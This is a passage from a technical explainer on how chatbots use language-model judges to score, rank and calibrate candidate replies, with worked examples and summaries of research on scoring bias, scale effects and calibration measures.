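| Advice with swifts | 6 | 7 | **13** | 8.5 | 14.5 |

The inflated judge moves every interest score halfway to 10. The swifts reply still scores higher on interest than the plain advice, but its lead shrinks from 3 points to 1.5, which no longer makes up for the 2 points it loses on relevance. Adding the same amount to both interest scores would not have changed the winner. The winner changes because the judge squeezes the scores together, which has the same effect as giving interest a lower weight. Judges that give nearly everything an 8 or a 9 for interest therefore make interest count for less than the developer intended.

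Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, studied this problem in models that score replies during training. They describe one reply with a 90% chance of beating a reference reply on each of two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The raw scores are log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which grow quickly as the probability p approaches 100%. The first reply gets 2.20 + 2.20 and the second gets −0.20 + 4.60, so both total 4.40, because the second reply's very high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score.

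Wang and colleagues solve this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities, ln(p), which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the two judgements are independent, the first reply has an 81% chance of being good on both counts and the second has a 45% chance. Taking logarithms changes the spacing between the scores for each quality but not their order. Wang and colleagues used this method in training, but the arithmetic is the same when a chatbot chooses between finished replies.

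### Comparing replies from different sources

Suppose a chatbot's search module gives its best reply a confidence of 0.9, and its storytelling module gives its best reply 0.8. If the search module's scores are 0.2 too high, its reply should score 0.7, and the chatbot should choose the story instead. It will choose the wrong reply even if each module ranks its own replies perfectly. Subtracting 0.2 from the search module's scores changes the choice because it lowers the scores of only some candidates.

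SlugBot, a chatbot that competed in the Alexa Prize, shows how developers ranked replies before a single language model could judge them all. Its replies came from modules for opinions, search results, stories, games and other things. Bowden, Cui and colleagues (2019) explain in *SlugBot* that every reply started with a confidence of 0.6, which the team had picked because it worked well, and that the software raised this number if the reply matched the context. An invitation to talk about video games got a 1 if the user had said "I like video games", but stayed at 0.6 if the user had said "I like dogs". In the second case, SlugBot could use the invitation only if it had nothing more relevant to say.

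The software then subtracted penalties, such as 0.15 for a reply from outside the module that was leading the conversation and 0.05 for an invitation the user had already heard. It broke ties at random. If the best reply did not score above 0.8, SlugBot tried to change the subject.

These numbers depend on one another. A search result that scored 0.9 for context in the middle of a game would drop to 0.75, and if nothing else scored higher, SlugBot would look for a new topic. If the penalty were 0.05, SlugBot would give the search result instead. The team set the weights by hand, so a confidence of 0.8 did not mean that users would like the reply 80% of the time, and it may have meant different things for different modules. Users' average ratings ranged from 3.08 for the modules that retrieved existing text to 3.58 for those in which SlugBot took the lead, with stories, facts or riddles. Some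 activities may be more fun, but a shared starting score of 0.6 does not account for that.

Today one judge can score replies from every source, but it may still favour some sources over others. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six models how confident they were in possible answers to multiple-choice questions. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, depending on how the researchers asked. A system that compares the model's own draft with text from elsewhere should therefore present both to the judge in the same way.

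Even that may not be enough, because wording also affects the scores. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that, on trivia questions, models gave a correct answer 11 points more confidence in its standard form than under another correct name. They gave the standard form only 6 points more confidence than a wrong answer from a different model. The choice of name affected confidence about twice as much as whether the answer was right, so a source that happens to word its answers as the judge does could rank higher for that reason alone.

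### Showing the number to the user

If a chatbot displays its confidence, the user may act on the number itself. For example, a user might double-check any answer with a confidence below 80%. If the chatbot labels 100 answers "90% confident" and only 70 are right, the user checks none of them and accepts 30 wrong answers instead of the expected 10. If the chatbot had displayed 70%, the user would have checked them all.

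Calibration only helps if people know what the number refers to. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. The interviewees could forgive low confidence in a right answer, but not high confidence in a wrong one. One said they would be "very mad" about the latter and would probably give up on AI altogether.

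However, they were reacting to imagined cases, and the effects were milder in the researchers' experiment with 5,151 people. At first, confidence labels and source information slightly influenced how people saw the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

People can also learn to correct for a misleading number. In the overconfident version of Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants believed 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten of 50 rounds and 19% in the last ten. But they found out after every round whether the AI had been right, and its overconfidence never changed. Chatbot users often don't find out until much later, if at all, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

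## Ways of getting a score from a language model

A developer can get a score from a language model in at least seven ways, and the choice of method can change which reply the user sees. Some methods need only the model's output text, while others need its token probabilities or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). The table shows what each method requires and how many extra model calls it takes to score four candidates.

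| Method | Extra calls | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number | 4 | Any capable model |
| Average over the possible numbers | 4 | Token probabilities |
| Use the probability of "yes" | 4 | Token probabilities |
| Compare pairs in both orders | 12 | Any capable model |
| Rank the whole list | 1 | A model that can read all the candidates at once |
| Use the writing model's confidence | 0 | Token probabilities from when it wrote the replies |
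| Train a small scorer on its internal state | 0 | The writing model's weights and a set of labelled answers |

### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for a score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a typical instruction to evaluate an answer for correctness, completeness and quality, and to return one number between a minimum and a maximum without explanation. The judge writes only a few tokens, so most of the computation goes into reading the prompt and the reply.

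Whole-number scores can produce ties between replies of different quality. If one reply deserves a 4.3 and another a 3.7, the judge may give both a 4.

The number can also change from one run to the next. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the same research group had seven judges rate the same texts twice with the same prompt, at a temperature of zero. The two ratings matched between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The lowest figure came from a ten-point scale, where an exact match is less likely than on a five-point one.

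### Averaging over the possible numbers

The motivation score in Inner Thoughts, the group-chat agent, was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. This method comes from G-Eval, which Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023. If p(s) is the probability that the judge gives to the rating s, then

score = Σ_s s × p(s)

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that such an average can separate two replies even if the same rating is the most likely one for both. In this invented example, the judge gives a 4 to a birdwatching reply that suggests a park and to another that lists equipment:

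| Rating | Park reply | Equipment reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 35% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 35% | 5% |
| **Most likely rating** | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | 4.30 | 3.70 |

The park reply's average is 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.35 = 4.30. The park reply came close to getting a 5, while the equipment reply came close to getting a 3, and the average preserves that difference. But the average doesn't show how spread out the probabilities are. A reply with equal chances of a 3 and a 5 averages 4.0, the same as a reply that is certain to get a 4.

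The probabilities of the ratings have to add up to 100%. If the judge puts 10% of its probability on tokens that aren't ratings, and the ratings' probabilities keep the same proportions, the park reply's sum falls from 4.30 to 3.87 for a reason unrelated to its quality. Wang and colleagues point out that G-Eval's sums can have this problem, and they rescale the probabilities to fix it. For developers who copy their method, the plain average in the paper's proof is a better choice than the formula in its main text, which exponentiates the probabilities first. That makes the probabilities more nearly equal and would give these two replies 3.26 and 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

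Some interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues worked with the top 20, which is enough for a five-point scale but may miss part of a 100-point one. If an interface returns no probabilities, a developer can ask for the rating many times at a temperature above zero and average the answers, but each repetition requires another call.

To test their method, Wang and colleagues had judges score answers from a range of models and compare the answers in pairs. They counted a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison disagreed, including when the scores tied but the comparison had a winner. With GPT-4o as the judge, plain scores from 1 to 5 conflicted with the comparison for 28.0% of pairs. Averaging reduced this to 25.5%, a 100-point scale reduced it to 24.0%, and the two together reduced it to 22.6%. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer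 ties, since breaking a tie at random would remove the conflict half of the time when the comparison has a winner.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared averages with most likely ratings and found mixed results. They tested two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies from existing benchmarks. With TypeSafe's Jev, the rounded average matched the human rating significantly more often than the most likely rating did on four of seven sets of texts, and never significantly less often. With Perplexity's Decider, the rounded average did significantly better on two sets and significantly worse on two others. Rounding discards the fractions that could separate one candidate from another, so the comparison did not test how well averages rank replies.

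Averaging probably helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may leave nearly all of the probability on a single rating.

### The probability of "yes"

A developer can also ask a language model a question such as "Is this a good reply?" and score the reply by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" 72% and "no" 8%, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 72 / (72 + 8) = 90%. LaMDA scored replies in a similar way, except that Google had trained it on human ratings of the qualities it scored.

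The probability of "yes" measures how likely a reply is to meet a threshold, not how far the reply exceeds it. Suppose a "good" reply is one that deserves at least a 4 out of 5. A plain reply has a 95% chance of deserving a 4 and a 5% chance of deserving a 3, while a more daring one has an 85% chance of deserving a 5 and a 15% chance of deserving a 3. The plain reply has the higher probability of "yes" (95% against 85%), even though the daring one has the higher average rating (4.70 against 3.95). If the developer instead asks whether the reply is "excellent", and only a 5 counts, the daring reply scores 85% and the plain one scores 0%.

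Decision models make this method very cheap. Jev costs 4.2 cents per million tokens of input and the Decider costs 2 cents, with no charge for output. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, ordinary language models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Part of that gap is due to the explanation the ordinary models wrote with each verdict, so asking them for one word would cost less.

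### Comparing pairs in both orders

A judge's verdict on two replies can depend on their order. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair once in each order and count disagreement as a tie. Comparing every pair this way takes 12 calls for four candidates and 1,560 for forty. A knockout tournament would take only 6 and 78 calls, but one bad verdict could eliminate the best reply.

The verdicts may not produce a consistent ranking. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It might also call A equal to B and B equal to C, but prefer A to C. Wang and colleagues used the swap-and-tie procedure with GPT-4o and found at least one such inconsistency in 24.3% of groups of five answers. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties.

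Their solution is to add up the probabilities from both orders instead of comparing the verdicts. Here is an invented case:

| | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| B shown first | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| **Sum** | 95 | 20 | 85 |

The judge picks whichever reply comes first, so the usual procedure would record a tie. But it favors the first reply more strongly when that reply is A, so A wins when the scores from the two orders are added. With GPT-4o, this method cut the share of inconsistent groups from 24.3% to 6.0% and raised the share of verdicts that matched the human-checked answers from 78.7% to 81.5%. A tie counted as wrong whenever the human-checked answer had a winner, so even breaking ties at random would have raised the share of matching verdicts a little.

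### Ranking the whole list

Listwise scoring takes the least compute of the ways to use a general-purpose judge, because the prompt contains the conversation only once. The judge can also compare the replies directly.

A reply's position in the list may affect its rank. A developer can shuffle the list, ask again and average the ranks, but each repetition adds a call. A reply's score may also depend on the other replies in the list. The same reply might get an 8 next to three weak drafts and a 6 next to three strong ones, so the scores are poorly suited to a fixed threshold. If the model returns only an order, the developer can't tell whether any of the replies is good, because the best of four bad replies still comes first.

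### The writing model's own confidence

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so using it as a score heavily favours short replies. If each token has a probability of 80%, a reply of twenty tokens has a probability of 1.2%, and a reply of forty has a probability of 0.013%. Developers therefore usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities, so that length matters less.

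Other measures look at how concentrated the probabilities were at each step, whichever token the software drew. Kang, Zhao and Song's self-certainty measures how far the probabilities across the whole vocabulary were from being equal, and averages this over the reply. Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, describe a similar measure that uses only the k most likely tokens at each step:

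C = −(1/k) Σ_j ln p_j

If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, C is 3.08. If they have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, C is 1.11. C is high when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and the others very little.

All of these scores measure how predictable the wording was, not how well the reply fits the user's message. A stock phrase can score very well, and a surprising fact about swifts would probably lower the score even if it made the reply more interesting. Shyamal and colleagues found that even on tasks with right and wrong answers, confidence measures often did little better than choosing a candidate at random.

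### A small scorer that reads the model's internal state

Shyamal and colleagues therefore looked at the model's internal state, which may hold information about a reply that the token probabilities don't show. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of a set of problems, typically a few hundred.
2. A program marks each answer right or wrong, for example by running code against a set of tests.
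3. For each answer, the software saves the numbers that the model's second-to-last layer computed at the final token.
4. A small neural network learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.
5. When the model writes several answers to a new problem, the network scores them and the highest score wins.

The small networks had between 2 and 7 million parameters and took about 0.2 milliseconds to score an answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning took between 25 and 137 milliseconds, but the small networks chose better answers in seven of eight coding comparisons. They also beat the best confidence measure by up to 9.1 percentage points in mathematics and 6.1 in coding.

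The scores run from 0 to 1, but they are not probabilities of being right, because training gives the right answers the same total weight as the wrong ones. If 90% of the training answers are right, an answer with a 90% chance of being right should therefore score about 0.5. The weighting doesn't affect the order of the answers, but a developer setting a threshold would have to allow for it.

This method would be harder to use in a chatbot, where people would have to supply the labels. The developer also needs the model's weights and a separate scorer for each model. Shyamal and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and code, not on back-and-forth conversation. Like the confidence measures, it uses signals from the model that wrote the reply without prompting that model to rate the reply.

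### Changing the range of the scale

A developer who asks for a number also has to choose a scale. In the main part of *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, GPT-5-mini answered 2,284 questions and then rated its own answers on 13 different ranges. The researchers changed only the minimum and maximum in the instruction, and converted all the ratings to a common scale from 0 to 100. These are some of the averages:

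| Range in the instruction | Open-ended requests | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 70.7 |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 69.7 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 71.0 |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 68.7 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 65.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 67.8 |

GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of its ratings on the scale from 0 to 5. Many of those answers may have deserved it, so the figure doesn't prove that the ratings were inflated. Rounding may explain part of the drop between the first two rows, since an answer worth 93 out of 100 rounds up to 5 out of 5 but down to 9 out of 10.

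Rounding to familiar numbers had a much larger effect on some unusual ranges. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of its ratings, which looks like a top mark but converts to only 80 out of 100. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer helped, especially on tasks with right and wrong answers. The share of ratings that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 range fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on one set of mathematics problems and from 93.7% to 28.6% on coding problems. For open-ended requests, where it is less clear what counts as a perfect answer, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

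Changing the range affected the level of the scores more than the order of the models. Eight models that had answered the same questions kept the same ranking on all six ranges the researchers tried. But each model's rank depended on its average over 500 answers, and averaging largely cancels out random changes. When the range changed, 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's individual ratings moved by more than 10 points. Best-of-N selection depends on individual ratings, so the stable ranking of models doesn't show that the same candidate would win on every range.

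The effect also appeared when Kim and colleagues had other models rate GPT-5-mini's answers to science and mathematics questions. Changing the rating range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of the ratings by more than 10 points with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge, and 99.1% with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

### Reversing or relabelling the levels

The direction of the scale should not matter either, if the instruction defines each number. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* tested this by changing "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and reversing the other levels to match. The seven judges rated texts from five existing benchmarks, not their own drafts. The researchers converted each reversed score back (on five-point scales, by subtracting it from 6) and checked whether it matched the original score.

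Some ratings change between runs even when the question is the same, so the researchers compared the effect of reversing the scale with the effect of asking the same question twice. When Gemma-4-31B rated summaries, 97.7% of its ratings stayed the same on a second run, but only 80.8% did when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 had a similar figure for the reversed scale, 81.9%, but only 86.2% of its ratings stayed the same on a second run, so reversal made much less difference. In 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversal reduced agreement more than repetition did. In 25, the difference was statistically significant and larger than 2 percentage points.

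Reversal can also change the order. On one benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's two rankings of the systems that wrote the texts had a rank correlation of only 0.29, though ordinary variation may explain some of the disagreement.

Kim and colleagues also tried averaging the scores from both directions. This brought the ratings closer to people's in 13 of 14 cases, usually slightly, but it takes twice as many calls. Averages produce fewer ties than whole numbers, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer ties rather than from cancelling out the effect of direction.

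The layout of the instruction can also change a score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with judges that had not written the replies. With GPT-4o on a set of 2,780 replies, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of the ratings. Replacing the numbers with letters changed 18.2%, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 16.5%. Ordinary variation between runs may account for part of these changes. Adding an example answer labelled as worth a 5 changed 45.5% of the ratings, but it also gave the judge useful information, so some of the new ratings may have been better.

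### Leaving an earlier score in the prompt

A chatbot that revises its drafts might leave the old score in the prompt when it asks for a new one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how the old score affects the new one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of decent but unexceptional quality and had eight other models rate them from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. Another also included a statement that the text was a revision, an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

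The added lines lowered seven of the eight judges' average ratings by 0.03 to 0.71 points. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1. The judges could not tell that the earlier scores were random, and a real low score would be some evidence about a text, but a developer who asks for a second rating usually wants one that is independent of the first.

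Averaging over token probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because the probabilities also change. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a 93% probability to a rating that began with a 5 and 7% to one that began with a 4. With the added lines, it gave practically all of the probability to a 4. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, so GPT-4.1 may have been responding more to being told of an earlier failure than to the score. But the researchers chose this text because the effect was strong, and their experiment can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

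Warning the judge didn't help with ratings. In a test with GPT-4.1 and a single text, the added lines lowered the rating by 0.43 points. The drop was 0.46 with an instruction to ignore the lines and 0.63 with an instruction to reason step by step. The safest solution is to remove the old score from the prompt.

### Why scores can cluster near the top and also shrink towards the middle

Some judges avoid both ends of the scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had GPT-5 and several other models rate clock faces that people had drawn for a test of cognitive impairment. Human raters had scored the drawings from 0, for something unrecognisable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one, and the sample included about 100 drawings from each level. Of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, GPT-5 gave 60 a score of 4, and of the 97 that people had scored 0,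 it gave 57 a score of 1.

Any imperfect rater will err towards the middle to some extent, because a 5 can only be misjudged as too low and a 0 as too high. But GPT-5 did so 34.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% for an image model trained on clock drawings. It did give 5s, but to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4 and only 22 of those that people had scored 5. Showing it 30 drawings with their scores raised its accuracy on the 5s from 22% to 52%, and on the 0s from 35% to 41%.

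GPT-5-mini, by contrast, gave its own answers the maximum score in 78.9% of its ratings, but the two models were rating very different things. Many of GPT-5-mini's answers were correct, while the clock drawings GPT-5 rated were spread evenly from worst to best. The instructions may also have contributed. GPT-5's instructions described all six levels, while GPT-5-mini's described only the two ends of the range and didn't explain how a 4 differs from a 5.

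One judge can even show both patterns. Suppose that a judge's score is 2 + 0.5h, where h is the human rating on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Replies | Human ratings | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| One from each level | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 |
| Three good drafts | 4, 4.4, 4.8 | 4, 4.2, 4.4 |

When the judge scores one reply from each level, it seems to avoid the ends of the scale, overrating the worst reply by 2 points and underrating the best by half a point. When it scores three good drafts, which are closer to what a strong chatbot chooses from, all the scores are near the top. The judge halves the differences between replies in both cases. If it also rounds to whole numbers, all three drafts get a 4, even though people rate the best 0.8 points above the worst.

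## Calibration, discrimination and inflated scores

The judge in the birdwatching example got both the level and the order of its scores wrong. A developer needs different statistics to measure the two faults.

### What it means for a score to be calibrated

Suppose a judge gives each reply a probability of meeting the user's need. Let o be 1 if the reply meets the need and 0 if it doesn't. The judge is calibrated if, for every probability p that it gives,

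P(o = 1 | score = p) = p

If the judge gives ratings instead of probabilities, the mean human rating takes the place of the success rate:

E[h(x, y) | s(x, y) = v] = v

A judge is calibrated if, for every score v, the replies it scores at v have an average human rating of v. In the birdwatching example, the judge gave an 8 to replies A and B, which people rated 7.0 and 4.5, an average of 5.75. A judge that gave both replies a 5.75 would have been calibrated for this pair but wrong about each reply, because calibration compares averages over groups of replies.

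Calibration depends on which replies are being scored. A judge that gives every on-topic reply a 70% chance of success is calibrated for a chatbot whose on-topic replies succeed 70% of the time. If the developer upgrades to a chatbot whose on-topic replies succeed 90% of the time, the same scores are 20 percentage points too low.

### Four measures, worked out on ten replies

In an invented example, a judge gives five replies a 90% chance of success and five others a 30% chance. Four of the first five and two of the second five succeed.

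Mean bias is the average difference between the score and the outcome:

mean bias = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)

The judge's average score is 60%, and six of the ten replies succeed, so the mean bias is zero. A positive bias means the scores are inflated. For ratings, the human rating replaces the outcome, so the birdwatching judge's bias is 8.0 − 5.75 = 2.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the replies into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. It takes the gap between the average score and the success rate in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of replies n_b in each bin:

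ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |average score in b − success rate in b|

The replies scored at 90% succeeded 80% of the time, and those scored at 30% succeeded 40% of the time. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. These errors offset each other in the mean bias because one was upward and the other downward.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, and lower is better:

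Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

A success scored at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a failure scored at 90% adds 0.81. At 30%, a success adds 0.49 and a failure adds 0.09. The total for the ten replies is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.49 + 3 × 0.09 = 2.10, which makes the Brier score 0.21. A judge that gave every reply 60% would have scored 0.24. Relative to that, separating a group that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time lowers this judge's score by 0.04, and getting both levels wrong by 10 points raises it by 0.01. The Brier score therefore combines discrimination and calibration.

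AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. The success has the higher score in 12, the two tie in 10, and the failure has the higher score in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

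A developer can count pairs in the same way when people give ratings. The birdwatching judge put two of the six pairs of replies in the same order as people did, tied one and reversed three. Counting the tie as half gives 2.5 / 6 = 0.42, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

### Good calibration with a useless order, and the reverse

Two more invented judges score the same ten replies. One gives every reply 60%, and the other gives the six successes 95% and the four failures 85%.

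| Judge | Mean bias | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 30%, partly right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 60% for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% for successes, 85% for failures | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The judge with perfect calibration can't help a chatbot choose a reply, because it gives every reply the same score. The inflated judge has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, but it will pick a successful reply whenever there is one. A developer who used either measure to choose a judge for best-of-N selection would reject the best judge for the task.

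A frontier model came fairly close to the inflated pattern in August 2026. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It stated a probability for each and then spent about three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had faulty statements, which left 87:

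| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probability estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning 50% to every problem. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It solved 23.5% of the 17 problems to which it assigned a probability of at least 75%, compared with 7.1% of the others, so a mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the ones it rated highest.

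Nine successes are too few to estimate an AUROC precisely, and some of the solved problems were closely related. The model was also predicting whether it would succeed, which is probably harder than judging a finished reply.

Scores can also exaggerate differences. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge's ratings with a human's on 20 pairs, each containing code recovered from compiled software and a tidied version of it. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both raters nearly always preferred the tidied version. But the judge's average gap between the two versions was 2.8 times as large as the human's. With only one human rater, it isn't clear whose gap was wrong. If it was the judge's, its scores would carry too much weight when added to another judge's.

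### Errors that cancel out

ECE keeps errors in different bins from cancelling, but errors within the same bin can still cancel. Suppose a judge gives 80% to each of 200 replies, half of them about birds and half about tax. The bird replies succeed 95% of the time and the tax replies 65% of the time. Overall, 160 of the 200 succeed, or 80%, so the ECE is zero even though the judge's scores are 15 points too low for birds and 15 points too high for tax.

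A chatbot that sends any reply scored above 75% and passes the rest to a person would send all 100 tax replies, including 35 bad ones. Its developer might see the ECE of zero and think the threshold was safe.

Calculating the error separately for replies about birds and replies about tax would reveal the problem. But the error for tax replies might in turn mask a difference between employees and the self-employed. A developer can only check the groups that they think of and have enough ratings for.

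### What counts as right when several replies are good

All of these measures require someone to decide which replies are right. That is easy for arithmetic but harder for a message from a new birdwatcher, which has many good replies.

A model's estimated confidence in a correct answer can fall because the question has other correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. A common way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to ask the question 20 times and count how often that answer comes up. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model gives acetaminophen 18 times, so its confidence is 90%. Asked for an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it gives acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Its confidence in acetaminophen is now 30%, although 18 of its 20 answers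 are still correct.

To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 12,000 factual questions with exactly one, two, four or six correct answers, such as a request to name one person who won a certain award between two given years. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta:

| Correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Confidence from repeated answers | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |
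| Probability that it calls its answer true | 79.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Confidence it states when asked | 94.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

As the questions became easier, every kind of confidence fell. Confidence from repeated answers was about right for questions with one answer and 26 points too low for those with six. Its ranking also worsened, with AUROC falling from 0.80 on single-answer questions to 0.75 on a mixture of all four kinds of question. The drop in confidence was nearly three times as large for the 70-billion-parameter model as for the 8-billion one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more of the correct answers and so spreads its replies among them.

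Their remedy, adding up the probabilities of the different answers instead of looking for the most common one, raised the AUROC on the mixture to 0.77. The sum shows how likely the model is to answer the question well, but there is only one sum per question, so it can't be used to choose between candidates.

The judge methods in the last two rows changed much less, because they score each answer separately. They also let a chatbot developer define success as "this reply would satisfy the user", which is different from being the best of the candidates. If four drafts are equally good, each has a 25% chance of being the best, even if each has a 95% chance of satisfying the user. Both probabilities can be calibrated, but a developer who reads the 25% as the chance of satisfying the user might throw away four good replies.

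### Models that chose between their own answers

The trouble with equally good answers also affects a large experiment on self-evaluation from November 2026. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 models write two different solutions to each problem in a set covering mathematics, factual knowledge and common sense. Each model then saw its two solutions in random order, chose the better one, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Three other language models compared the same solutions, and the choice counted as correct if it matched the preference of at least two of them.

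Over 17,420 choices, the models' average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when they were correct than when they were incorrect. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, they were more confident when incorrect. A developer who used this confidence to decide which choices to trust would gain almost nothing.

Average calibration error can understate how wrong a model's most confident scores are, as it does for JiuZhang3.0-7B, a small mathematics model. The model gave about 54% of its choices a confidence near 50%, and 49.4% of those were correct, so these scores were very well calibrated. It gave another 44% a confidence of around 98.5%, but only 58.3% of those were correct. The average error across the two groups, weighted by size, is about 18 points, but a system that acted only on the confident choices would have an error of about 40 points.

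Woo and colleagues therefore recommend checking each category of problem separately and counting a category as a success only if the model is both accurate and calibrated there. Their check compares average confidence with accuracy in each category, so errors in opposite directions can still cancel out within a category.

Another weakness of the experiment is that no person or answer key decided which solution was better, even in mathematics. The three judges had to prefer one solution even if both were correct, and in those cases a mismatch with them is weak evidence of bad judgement. They were unanimous between 53% and 75% of the time, depending on the dataset. Counting only the unanimous cases raised the confidence gap to just 0.008, and 38% of the choices made with at least 90% confidence still went against the judges. Noise from split votes therefore can't account for the result, though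 the judges are all language models and could favour the same style.

Eleven of the thirteen models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The other two were Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from 2024. The small models matched the judges' preference between 50% and 62% of the time, and guessing would have matched it 50% of the time. They could barely tell the solutions apart, so it isn't surprising that their confidence was uninformative, and the experiment is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

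### Hopeful results from 2022 and mixed ones from 2026

The best-known earlier study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, was more encouraging. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's models answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, mathematics and programming. They then showed the model the question and one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

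With worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were well calibrated, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, could usefully separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Larger models did better on most measures. Adding more examples mainly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. Showing the model several of its other answers before it judged one also helped, which is a reason to let a judge see all the candidates. But the researchers noticed that models tended to find their own answers more plausible, an early sign of self-preference.

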